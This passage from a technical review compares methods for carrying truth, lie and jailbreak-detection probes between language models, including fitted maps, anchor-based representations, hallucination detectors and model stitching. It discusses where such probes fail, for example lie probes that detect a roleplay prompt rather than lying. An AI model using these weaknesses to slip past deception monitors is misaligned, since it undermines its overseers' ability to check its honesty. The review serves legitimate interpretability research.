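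They computed a family of directions for each model,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ d,

where d is the mean difference and Σ measures how much activations vary among examples with the same label. When λ is very large, w_λ is the mean difference. Smaller values put less weight on directions along which examples with the same label vary a lot. The best truth probes had λ close to the average variance per dimension. In Gemma, the mean difference itself had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.97 for the best probe.

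The best truth probes were poor at steering, even within their own model. Sadeghi and Becker measured steering by how much a direction increased the log-likelihood of a question's correct answer relative to its most likely false answer. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that a direction could not score higher just by disturbing the model more. The best probes had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker therefore transferred the regularised probe for detection and the mean difference for steering.

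The table shows the truthfulness results for all six pairs. "Share kept" is the amount by which the carried probe's AUROC exceeds 0.5, divided by the same amount for the receiving model's own probe. The carried AUROCs are calculated from these shares. The last column compares the steering effect of the carried mean difference with that of the receiving model's own mean difference.

| From → to | Own AUROC | Carried AUROC | Share kept, ridge | Share kept, rotation | Steering effect kept |
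|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.96 | 0.87 | 81% | 80% | 64% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.97 | 0.92 | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.96 | 0.88 | 83% | 83% | 54% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.97 | 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 53% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.96 | 0.92 | 91% | 93% | 62% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.96 | 0.91 | 89% | 90% | 69% |

This is good evidence that the three models' truth directions correspond, because the maps were fitted without any truth labels or TruthfulQA answers. The drop is smaller than the one Bakker and Louizos found using shared reference examples, where AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on a two-answer version of TruthfulQA, though their probes had a different task.

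The rotation carried the truth probes about as well as the ridge map did, which suggests that these models' representations of truth differ mostly in orientation. This is also a stronger result than that of the rotation in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, which brought the correlation between two models' scores only to about 0.31, even though it was fitted to the truth probes of attention heads. For sentiment, however, the rotation did clearly worse than ridge on probes carried into Gemma. It kept 57 percent of the above-chance AUROC for probes from Llama and 76 percent for probes from Qwen, while ridge kept 86 and 91 percent.

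Sadeghi and Becker also tried each rule on the kind of direction meant for the other. Truth probes carried into Gemma by the steering rule kept only 10 percent of their above-chance AUROC. Gemma's mean difference, carried into the other models by the probe rule, no longer steered them towards true answers. As in model H, much of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that do not help to separate true from false, and a map that predicts those directions well can swamp a probe with them.

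Steering directions transferred less well than probes in all six truthfulness pairs. For sentiment, they kept 65 to 93 percent of their effect, and only from Llama to Qwen did they keep a larger share than the probe. The sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet they had about 70 percent of its steering effect. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to the large part of Gemma's mean difference that is unrelated to sentiment. Low cosine similarity between a carried direction and the receiving model's own is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

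A third label produced a similar gap between probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions and recorded whether any of its six attempts at each was correct. Carried probes for this label kept 89 to 96 percent of their above-chance AUROC. Steering with a carried mean difference made the models say "I don't know" more often on questions where they had been wrong and inconsistent, but the increase was only 30 to 79 percent as large as with each model's own direction.

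These figures come from three models, and each model appears in four of the six pairs, so the pairs are not six independent confirmations. For example, Gemma's unusual mean difference affects all four pairs that include Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker also tested transfer at only one layer per model.

### Why the share kept flatters the carried probe

Keeping 81 to 91 percent sounds like a small loss, but AUROC can't rise above 1, so differences between good probes look small. A measure without this ceiling is d′, the distance between the average scores of true and false statements, in standard deviations. Suppose that both groups of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The difference between a random true statement's score and a random false one's then has mean d′ and variance 2, so the chance that it is positive is

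AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If a carried probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the model's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, the carried probe keeps 85 percent of the own probe's AUROC above chance. But it keeps only 68 percent of the separation between true and false statements as measured by d′, which is 1.81 for the carried probe and 2.66 for the model's own.

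The difference matters most to someone who can tolerate few false alarms. If both probes wrongly flag 1 percent of true statements as false, the model's own probe catches 63 percent of false statements, while the carried probe catches 30 percent, even though it "keeps 85 percent".

Sadeghi and Becker make the same correction. Measured by d′, the carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent of the separation between scores across truthfulness and sentiment. They still kept a larger share than the steering directions in all six truthfulness pairs, but in only three of the six sentiment pairs. This comparison is rough, because the share for probes is based on separation between scores and the share for steering directions on a change in the model's preferences.

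### How a poorly fitting map can carry a probe

The maps predicted activations much less well on TruthfulQA than on Wikipedia. R², the share of the variation in the target activations that a map predicts, was 0.48 to 0.70 on held-out Wikipedia texts but only 0.13 to 0.26 on TruthfulQA answers. It seems surprising that a map that misses at least 74% of the variation could carry a probe with so little loss.

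A probe can transfer well through a map with a low R² because the map has to predict only one number, the probe's score. Suppose truth accounts for 1 percent of the variance in A's activations, and the reverse map predicts this part perfectly but only 13 percent of the remaining variance. Its R² is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.13, or about 0.14, yet the carried probe works exactly as well on B as it did on A. A map with a much higher R² could fail to predict the truth part at all. R² shares this weakness with CKA because high-variance directions dominate both.

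The results support this. The probes carried from Llama to Gemma and from Llama to Qwen both used reverse maps with an R² of about 0.15 on TruthfulQA, but they kept 89 and 81 percent of the above-chance AUROC. The two probes carried from Gemma used maps that fitted much better, with an R² of about 0.25, and kept 91 and 89 percent. A better measure than R² would be the correlation between A's actual probe scores and the scores that the map predicts from B's activations for the same statements.

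The low R² still makes the losses hard to interpret, because some of them may arise from fitting the maps without any examples of a question followed by an answer. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker could never conclude under their criteria that a pair of models does not share a direction. Fitting the maps on questions and answers unrelated to TruthfulQA would reduce the mismatch without using the test material.

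### What a wording-only classifier might score

Some of the transfer may also come from wording that correlates with truth. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so true answers are often denials, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine". A probe that detects denials would do better than chance on such data, and a map fitted on Wikipedia would probably transfer that probe, since negation is common in ordinary text.

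In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how well such cues distinguish true answers from false ones. They gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including its length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging, but not the question. On 790 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715. Without the negation features, its AUROC fell to 0.592.

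Garg suggests comparing probes with what can be predicted from the text alone. If we use the wording classifier's 0.715 as the baseline instead of chance (0.5), the carried truth probes keep roughly 64 to 83 percent of the receiving model's advantage over the baseline, rather than 81 to 91 percent. Even the weakest carried probe, at 0.87, is well above 0.715, so these six features cannot explain the transfer.

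A more capable wording classifier might explain more of it. Namjoo and colleagues mention a language model fine-tuned to choose between TruthfulQA answers without seeing the questions, which was right 83 percent of the time. That figure is too high for a wording baseline, because a language model can also use facts about the world from its training. The right baseline for the carried probes probably lies between these two classifiers.

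The version of the dataset also matters. Namjoo and colleagues tested the newer two-answer version of TruthfulQA. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the dataset's creators explain that they chose false answers similar in format and length to the true ones where possible. Sadeghi and Becker used the older lists of several answers per question, where wording may reveal more about which answers are true. However, a probe that reads one answer at a time cannot use the best-known shortcuts in the older lists, such as picking the odd answer out, because they require seeing all the options together.

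Namjoo and colleagues also removed the answer pairs whose wording most revealed which answer was true, leaving 476 pairs on which their classifier scored only 0.528. Testing the carried probes on these pairs would be a simple way to measure how much of their success depends on negation and style. Testing them on a different truth dataset, which Sadeghi and Becker did not do, would also help. Probes trained on TruthfulQA often fail on other datasets even within a single model, so a probe that transfers between models on TruthfulQA may still not detect truth in general.

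### Weaker transfer between small models

The solo project on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Its debiased CKA between families was about 0.2, too high to be due to chance (none of 500 random shuffles matched it), but the average over all layer pairs was only 0.05 to 0.11.

The author then fitted maps on 10,000 general texts and used them to transfer probes between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The transferred probes recognised sports news with 71 percent accuracy and toxic text with 64 percent, and were near chance on the sentiment of film reviews. Transfer was much better between two Llama models, where the sports probe reached 97 percent, compared with 98.6 percent for the receiving model's own probe. The author concluded that transfer between model families was too weak to be useful, but did not test truth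 probes.

Lee and Kondor had much more success with larger models. They trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and carried them to other models with ridge maps fitted on unlabelled texts, after removing directions that none of their probes used. The table gives AUROCs for the original probes and for three of the receiving models, including one with random weights.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-7B (source) | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
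|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Here, the sentiment probe performed almost as well after being carried between families, while in the small models it performed near chance. Model size may explain some of this difference but cannot explain all of it, because probes carried within a family worked well even in small models, both from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to the 3-billion-parameter one and between the small Llama models. Transfer between families may still need larger models, but none of these three studies varied size while keeping everything else fixed.

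The amount of text used to fit the maps is a less likely cause, because the small-model project used about as many texts as Sadeghi and Becker did and its maps had fewer entries to estimate. But for sports news, its map between families scored 50 percent when fitted on the task's own texts and 71 percent when fitted on general text. Fitting on the task's own texts should usually work better, so this result suggests a problem with fitting the maps, such as too few task texts for so many entries. That makes the low scores weaker evidence about the models themselves.

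Many of the project's maps were also restricted to a low rank, so they could carry only a limited number of directions. Such a map tends to keep the directions with the most variance, which might not include the one a probe uses. Between the two Llama models, the sports probe's accuracy stayed near chance until the rank passed 32 and reached 97 percent at rank 128. Lee and Kondor found a similar effect in artificial data. When they added irrelevant variation and kept only the directions with the most variance, the accuracy of transferred probes fell from nearly 100 to 57 percent, while accuracy with an unrestricted map stayed at 99 percent. But raising the rank to 256 did not help with sentiment or toxicity between Gemma and Qwen, so the restriction alone probably does not explain those results.

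The choice of layers may have contributed too. The small-model project used the pair of layers with the highest CKA, layer 18 in Gemma and layer 23 in Qwen, both late in their networks. Sadeghi and Becker chose middle layers before looking at the results. The layers with the highest CKA are not necessarily the best for transferring a particular probe.

The studies also measured success differently. The small-model project reported accuracy, which depends on the probe's threshold between its two labels, while Lee and Kondor and Sadeghi and Becker reported AUROC, which doesn't. In the example with model H, a threshold of 3 separates true from false perfectly. If a constant error in the map lowered every score by 10, the probe would call all four statements false. Its accuracy would be 50 percent, but its AUROC would still be 1. Maps fitted on general text could easily make such an error on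 film reviews. Maps fitted on the task's own texts should get the average right, so this error would not explain their poor results.

Differences between tasks probably explain some of the gap, but not for sentiment, which transferred well in both studies of larger models. The film reviews were short, though, whereas Sadeghi and Becker's probes read up to 120 words of each Yelp review, which gives a model many more signs of the writer's opinion. Transfer can also vary greatly between tasks for the same two models. When Lee and Kondor carried probes from Qwen to Mistral, the sentiment probe kept nearly all of its AUROC, but the jailbreak probe's fell from 0.97 to 0.67. So neither the good transfer of sentiment and toxicity probes nor the poor results in small models can settle whether a truth probe will transfer.

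## Carrying a truth probe between models with shared reference examples

Carrying probes between models with fitted maps requires a new map for every pair of models. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) introduced relative representations, which avoid this fitting. Every model processes the same list of reference texts, called anchors. The researcher then describes each activation by its angles to the anchors' activations in the same model. This description has one number per anchor, in the order of the list, so it has the same length in every model and each number refers to the same anchor.

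### Angles to anchors

If h(x) is a model's activation for text x, its angle to anchor a is

θ(x, a) = arccos( h(x)·h(a) / (|h(x)| |h(a)|) ),

and the relative representation of x is the list of its angles to all the anchors. Moschella and colleagues used the cosines of these angles, while Bakker and Louizos use the angles themselves.

In the next example, model P has two numbers per activation and model R has three. The anchors can be any three neutral texts.

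| Text | Label | Model P | Model R | Angles to anchors 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | |
| Anchor 2 | | (0, 1) | (2, 1, −2) | |
| Anchor 3 | | (0, −1) | (−2, −1, 2) | |
| Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. | true | (1, 1) | (3, 3, 0) | 45°, 45°, 135° |
| The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | true | (−1, 1) | (1, −1, −4) | 135°, 45°, 135° |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | false | (1, −1) | (−1, 1, 4) | 45°, 135°, 45° |
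| The Spanish word "silla" means "neighbor". | false | (−1, −1) | (−3, −3, 0) | 135°, 135°, 45° |

The angles are the same in both models. They average (90°, 45°, 135°) for the true statements and (90°, 135°, 45°) for the false ones, a difference of (0, −90, 90). A probe that uses this difference as its direction subtracts the second angle from the third, up to scale. It scores both true statements 90 and both false ones −90, so a probe trained on P has an AUROC of 1 on R without any change.

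The angles between a model's activations stay the same if all the activations are rotated, reflected or multiplied by one positive number, but they can change if the same vector is added to every activation. If we add (0, 10) to every activation in P, anchors 2 and 3 become (0, 11) and (0, 9), which point the same way. Every statement then makes the same angle with both, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.5. Moschella and colleagues rely on normalisation inside the network to keep activations centred. Bakker and Louizos compute angles from raw activations, so a difference between two models' average activations could reduce their accuracy somewhat. A fitted map would correct for that difference through its constant term.

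The method still carries a direction from one model to the other, which is easiest to see with cosines. A linear probe with weight w_j on anchor j gives the score

Σ w_j cos θ(x, a_j) = ( Σ w_j h(a_j)/|h(a_j)| ) · h(x)/|h(x)|.

The bracket is a direction in the model's own activation space, a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. In a second model, the direction is the sum of that model's activations for the same anchors, with the same weights. In the example, the weights (0, 1, −1) give the direction (0, 2) in P and (4/3, 2/3, −4/3) in R. Angles close to 90° behave almost the same way. The probe can therefore use only directions that are weighted sums of the anchors' activations, much as Armstrong and colleagues found that a linear map cannot carry a direction along which its training data never vary.

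Moschella and colleagues tested the method on classifiers for text and images. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on top of an English language model to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, then gave it Spanish reviews processed by a separately trained Spanish model. With raw activations, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 44 percent. With translated reviews as anchors, it was 83 percent. Matching Wikipedia sentences gave 79 percent, so the anchors did not have to come from the task. But the classifier's label was a property of the text, and the experiment did not test whether models also represent in the same way something they compute themselves, such as which answer is right.

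### Using all layers at once

Computing angles at a single layer requires the researcher to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of the other. Bakker and Louizos avoid this choice by joining the activations from all layers into one long vector g(x) before computing the angles. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 4,096 entries each, this vector has 131,072 entries. Taking its angle with each of 300 anchors reduces it to 300 numbers.

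The dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so

cos θ(x, a) = Σ_ℓ |h_ℓ(x)| |h_ℓ(a)| cos θ_ℓ(x, a) / ( |g(x)| |g(a)| ),

where ℓ runs over the layers. Layers with longer activations count for more. If activations at one layer are ten times as long as at another, that layer gets a hundred times the weight. Bakker and Louizos do not rescale the layers first, so the "all-layer" angle may in practice depend mostly on a few of them. It worked about as well as single layers chosen on validation data, though, and nobody had to choose.

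### Trivia questions in six models

The main experiment used two Llama models, three Qwen models and Mistral-7B, all with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, SciQ (school science) and the general-knowledge part of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. Each question had two or four lettered options. Bakker and Louizos recorded the activations just before the model answered and trained a probe to predict which option was correct. The 300 anchors were other questions from the same dataset and didn't need labels.

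The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models. For the carried probes, the average covers all 30 ordered pairs.

| Test | Own probe | Carried probe | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.891 | 0.725 | 69% |
| MMLU, two options | 0.962 | 0.959 | 87% |
| SciQ, two options | 0.994 | 0.992 | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 0.841 | 0.735 | 55% |
| MMLU, four options | 0.948 | 0.933 | 79% |
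| SciQ, four options | 0.986 | 0.979 | 91% |

The carried probes average an AUROC of 0.887 over the six tests. The average rises to 0.896 if the researcher picks the source model whose probe does best on the other source models, which requires no labels from the receiving model. With this choice, the carried probes keep 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so a raw probe can be moved between them unchanged. Across all the trivia tasks, including predicting the model's own choice, raw probes moved between these two models averaged 0.48 and anchored probes averaged 0.94. Varying the number of anchors between 100 and 400 made little difference, though on two-option TruthfulQA, results were slightly worse with more anchors.

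TruthfulQA is the exception to these good results. Bakker and Louizos attribute the gap mainly to Llama-3.2-3B, where probes from the other five models averaged 0.464, although that model's own probe worked well. Leaving it out raises the average for carried probes only to about 0.78, so Llama-3.2-3B does not explain the whole loss.

### The correct option or the model's choice

Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on two-option TruthfulQA, with 55.8 percent of answers right. Across all 36 combinations of model and test, the receiving model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the AUROC of the probes carried into it. We would expect this if the carried probes detect the option the model is about to choose rather than the correct one.

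Suppose a probe's score depends only on the model's choice between A and B, and the model is right with probability p whichever option is correct. Take one question whose answer is B and one whose answer is A. With probability p² the model gets both right, and the probe ranks them correctly. With probability 2p(1 − p) it gets exactly one right. It has then made the same choice twice, so the scores tie and count as half. If it gets both wrong, the ranking is wrong. Therefore

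AUROC = p² + p(1 − p) = p.

A perfect detector of the model's choice would score 0.69 on TruthfulQA, 0.87 on MMLU and 0.96 on SciQ. With four options, it would score 0.70, 0.86 and 0.94, provided wrong choices are spread evenly. The carried probes beat these figures by only 0.03 to 0.09.

A probe could gain that much by also picking up how firmly the model has settled on its choice. Let c be the chance that the probe's signal is stronger for a right choice than for a wrong one. The AUROC for two options becomes

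p² + 2p(1 − p)c.

The carried probes' 0.725 on TruthfulQA requires a c of only about 0.59. The MMLU and SciQ scores require about 0.9, which is high but perhaps possible on easy questions. The scores of the models' own probes on TruthfulQA would require about 0.97, which is hard to believe if those probes detect only confidence, since the questions are designed around misconceptions. These probes therefore probably also detect either truth or wording that correlates with it.

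Two further results support the same conclusion. First, training on harder questions gave no advantage once a probe was carried to another model. Models choose correctly on 96 percent of two-option SciQ questions, so a probe trained on them can hardly distinguish the correct option from the chosen one. Yet when carried to another model and tested on TruthfulQA, these probes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.725 for probes trained on TruthfulQA itself. Second, probes trained to predict the model's choice carried over almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.97 on every test.

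The explanation does not fully fit the result on Llama-3.2-3B, where the score was 0.464. A choice detector should have scored about 0.56 there, unless the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers or its choices were harder to detect from outside.

Bakker and Louizos take the correlation with accuracy as a sign that transfer into weak models is unreliable. A simpler explanation is that the probe detects which option the model is about to choose, and this is easy to test. On two-option questions that the receiving model gets wrong, a perfect choice detector would have an AUROC of 0, while a probe for the correct option would stay above 0.5. Until someone reports the AUROC on those questions, the trivia results are strong evidence that models represent their upcoming choice in compatible ways, but much weaker evidence that they represent truth in compatible ways.

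### From 1 billion to 70 billion parameters

A separate experiment with two-option MMLU questions from all subjects used three Llama models of very different sizes.

| Probe trained on | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

The probe from the smallest model (1B) did far better on the largest model (70B) than on the model it came from, and nearly as well as the 70B model's own probe. Transfer in the other direction failed. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the large models' probes may rely on richer distinctions that the 1B model lacks or encodes differently.

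A choice detector would also do better on the 70B model, because that model chooses correctly more often. But it would score near 0.5 on the 1B model only if that model were close to guessing, and then the 0.682 scored by the 1B model's own probe would need another explanation. Both accounts may be partly right. All three models belong to one family, so these results provide little evidence about transfer between models from different developers.

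### New families and the failure in mathematics

Bakker and Louizos then fixed their choice of source probes and applied them to three models outside the original six. The AUROC for the correct option, averaged over the six trivia tests, was 0.902 on OLMo-3-7B, 0.936 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.944 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. These figures match or exceed the average within the original pool. On two-option TruthfulQA, the carried probes reached 0.81 to 0.87, compared with 0.89 to 0.93 for the new models' own probes, so the earlier poor result on that test is not inherent to the dataset.

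Results for probes that detect unsafe responses varied more between models. On Toxic-chat, a set of real user requests, the probes scored 0.876 on OLMo, 0.726 on Gemma and 0.669 on GPT-OSS.

The clearest failure was in mathematics, where the probe used the first 128 tokens of a model's solution to predict whether its final answer would be right. Among four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B), probes carried from another model averaged 0.752, or 0.780 with the best source model chosen in advance, compared with 0.818 for probes trained on the model itself. Probes carried to GPT-OSS-20B scored only 0.524. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.787, so the information was present in the model, but not in the part of its representation that the carried probes read.

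GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the model's components. Bakker and Louizos mention this as a possible cause. It can't be the full explanation, because trivia probes carried into GPT-OSS very well. Another possible cause is that GPT-OSS reasons at length before it presents a solution, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of writing from the other models' opening steps. Comparing the models on identical written solutions would remove that difference.

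It is therefore hard to predict when a probe will score poorly on a new model, and the overall similarity between the two models helps little. For the safety probes, how closely two models agreed on the distances between anchors had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the average AUROC of the probes carried between them. CKA did not reliably predict transfer either.

The anchors are arranged somewhat similarly in different models. Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the distances among them. They matched 21 percent correctly, compared with 0.16 percent for random matching. Between models from different families, they matched 5 to 10 percent. These matches come from whatever the prompts have in common, most of which is unrelated to safety or truth.

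### Relations inside a response

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies hallucination detection, labeling a model's own answer truthful if it agrees with a reference answer or admits ignorance. It first tests three models of about 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral-3, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. Three published detectors, including Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probe, worked well on the model that supplied their training data but performed near chance on the other two.

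This failure is weaker evidence against a shared direction than it looks. The detectors were applied to another model without shared reference examples or a map between the models' representations, so they would have failed even if those representations differed only by a rotation.

The proposed remedy is to use relations within a single response, such as the distances between the activations of its tokens. In a first test that used no learned relations, Deng and colleagues trained small neural networks on several kinds of feature from one model and tested them on the same kinds of feature from another. The ranges cover five pairs of models.

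| Features | AUROC on the other model |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.47–0.52 |
| Relations between layers | 0.56–0.60 |
| Relations between tokens | 0.62–0.67 |
| Relations between blocks of entries | 0.64–0.67 |
| All three together | 0.69–0.73 |

Despite the name, these features are not coordinate-free in the way that angles to anchors are. For tokens, the feature is

z = (1/r) Σ_t Σ_{s≠t} α_ts h_s,

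where r is the number of tokens, h_s is the activation at token s and α_ts is a weight that depends on how far apart the activations at t and s are. If we rotate a model's activations, the distances and weights stay the same, but z rotates with the activations. The feature is still a weighted average of activations, padded with zeros so that all models have equally long vectors. Its better transfer must come from something that survives mismatched coordinates. The length of z would survive, and so might patterns in how activations vary over a response, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

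The full CHORD detector learns the relations instead of fixing them. To prepare it for unfamiliar models, training repeatedly holds out one source model and favours changes that improve performance on that model. Deng and colleagues trained the detector on two of three model families and tested it on the third, using eight models and seven sets of tasks that ranged from trivia to programming. CHORD came first in all 56 combinations of model and task, with an average AUROC of 0.804. The best competitor, InterrogateLLM, which needs no training on labelled activations, averaged 0.715, and ordinary trained detectors averaged 0.498 to 0.518.

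Both additions raised the average, which fell to 0.708 without the learned relations and to 0.727 without the practice on held-out models. Both scores are close to InterrogateLLM's. When the model stayed the same and only the task was new, ordinary detectors recovered to between 0.637 and 0.680, so what they had learned about hallucination was useful but tied to one model.

These results make it likely that wrong answers produce similar patterns in different model families. They do not show that the families share a truth direction, because CHORD is a nonlinear detector trained on labelled answers from several models at once. Uncertainty about an answer could also produce such patterns, even if the model does not represent the answer as false.

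### Instructed lies in three small models

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) also used anchors, this time to test a probe for lying on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, three models from different developers with at most 3.8 billion parameters each. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once when told to play a fiction game in which a stated falsehood is true. Nyoma described the activations by their cosine similarities to 48 neutral anchors and trained a probe to separate honest answers from lies. Probes carried between model families scored from 0.87 to 0.98, with a mean of 0.933.

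The sample is small, but the prompts are a bigger problem. All the lies came with the same long roleplay instruction, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected only the roleplay, and nothing about lying, would separate the two groups perfectly. Marks and Tegmark would also count these false answers as compliance.

Nyoma added a second game, bluffing, in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other, in a different model family, averaged 0.821, so the exact wording of the first game can't be the only reason the probes transfer. In both games, though, the model is asked for a falsehood, so the probes may detect the request rather than the lie.

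Prompt length is another possible explanation. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the others, probes between Qwen and SmolLM2 still scored 0.87 to 0.90. But results involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and the probe from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma found that the filler changes Phi-3's activations unusually strongly and treats the question as unresolved for that model. To reverse the ranking, the filler must have moved the honest answers past the lies along the direction the probe uses, which should not happen if that direction is specific to lying.

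Steering also suggests that the direction partly represents fiction. Adding it to Qwen's activations during honest answers on eight test facts produced incoherent, story-like answers, such as "Snowfall" instead of Everest, and no plausible lies. A better comparison would put the honest answers inside the same game, with an equally long instruction to tell the truth, so that only honesty differs.

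## Whether shared directions do the same work

A probe that works on two models shows that both carry some information in matching directions, but not that either model uses it. Suppose two imaginary models both have the activation (1, 1) for every true statement and (−1, −1) for every false one. When asked whether a statement is true, model X's later layers answer "yes" if the first entry is positive, while model Y's check the second entry instead. The models' activations and answers are identical, so every similarity score is perfect, and a probe that reads only the first entry works on both. But adding (3, 0) to the activation of a false statement gives (2, −1), which makes X answer "yes" while Y still answers "no".

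Adding the mean difference, (2, 2), would change both answers because it includes both entries. Successful steering with a mean difference therefore doesn't show which part of it affects the later layers. A model's answers might also depend on neither entry, which is one possible explanation for why few answers changed when Usama and Chang removed the directions that best predicted correctness.

### How stitching works

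One way to test whether two models use information alike is to feed one model's activations into the other's later layers. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method, called model stitching, for image networks in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general tool. The researcher runs an input through the early layers of model A, converts the activation with a small adapter, usually a linear one, and passes the result to the later layers of model B. Both models stay fixed, and only the adapter learns. If A_≤ℓ stands for A's first ℓ layers, B_>m for B's layers after layer m and s for the adapter, the stitching penalty is

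min_s loss(B_>m ∘ s ∘ A_≤ℓ) − loss(B).

A penalty near zero means that B's later layers do as well with A's activations as with B's own.

When Bansal and colleagues stitched image networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the error rose by at most 3 percentage points, although the CKA between such networks could be as low as zero. Stitching can succeed despite a low CKA because the adapter can discard whatever B's later layers don't need, including noise that lowers CKA. As a control, they also stitched from networks with random weights, and the increase in error was large, especially when the random layers replaced many of B's layers. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests the same control for measuring how much the adapter learns by itself.

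Researchers can train the adapter to minimise B's loss on a task, or to predict B's activations for the same inputs. The second method produces the same kind of fitted map that is used to carry truth probes between models. Chen and colleagues chose it for language models because it takes less compute than training through the later layers. They stitched pairs of models from the same family and measured the loss in predicting the next token of web text. The last column of the table converts the rise in loss, Δ, into e^(−Δ). This is the probability the stitched model gives to the right token, as a fraction of the probability the later model usually gives it, averaged geometrically over tokens.

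| Early layers → later layers | Later model's own loss | Stitched loss | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 43% |
| Pythia-160M → Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 54% |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 73% |
| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 76% |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B → Gemma-2-2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 81% |

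Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals, but this seems overstated for the pairs that keep about 40 percent. Part of the loss in performance may occur because a small model's early layers extract less information from the text. GPT-2 medium's later layers, when fed by GPT-2 small, perform almost exactly as well as GPT-2 small alone (3.08 against 3.07).

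This explanation does not work for Gemma, where joining the 2B model's early layers to the 9B model's later layers gives worse performance than either model alone. Mapping the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back again raised the loss by less than 1 percent, so the mapped activations still contained nearly all the information the 2B model needs. The 9B model's later layers apparently need that information in another form. Chen and colleagues also attribute the gap in performance to differences in how the two models use their activation spaces.

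These losses are weak evidence that a stitched model keeps information about truth, because the next word of a web page rarely depends on whether a statement is true. A stitched model could lack that information entirely and still have almost the same average loss. To test for it, a researcher would have to ask the stitched model about true and false statements and compare its answers with those of the original models.

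### Why an adapter can join unlike networks

An adapter trained on the task itself can succeed even when the two networks have little in common. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small image networks could be highly accurate when the adapter fed the output of a late layer in one into a much earlier layer of another. They suggested that the adapter produces activations that happen to work but differ from those the receiving layers normally get.

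Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks trained on entirely different tasks, and even stitched random noise into image classifiers. In one experiment, they took the early layers from a network that classified patches of plain colour and the later layers from one that recognised handwritten digits with 99 percent accuracy. They trained the adapter to turn each colour into a particular digit. The stitched network was 100 percent accurate wherever they joined the two, although no patch contained anything like a digit.

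In their noise experiments, Smith and colleagues replaced the early layers with a random vector for each class, plus some variation around it. A network trained on ImageNet photographs classified this noise with 97 to 100 percent accuracy at the four later joining points, compared with 76 percent for the original network on photographs. At the two earliest points, accuracy stayed below 5 percent.

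Their explanation is that the activations form well-separated clusters, which an adapter can relabel at will. To see why, let the columns of C be the centres of k clusters in A, and let the columns of W be k activations that make B give any answers we like. If the centres are linearly independent, the matrix

M = W (CᵀC)⁻¹ Cᵀ

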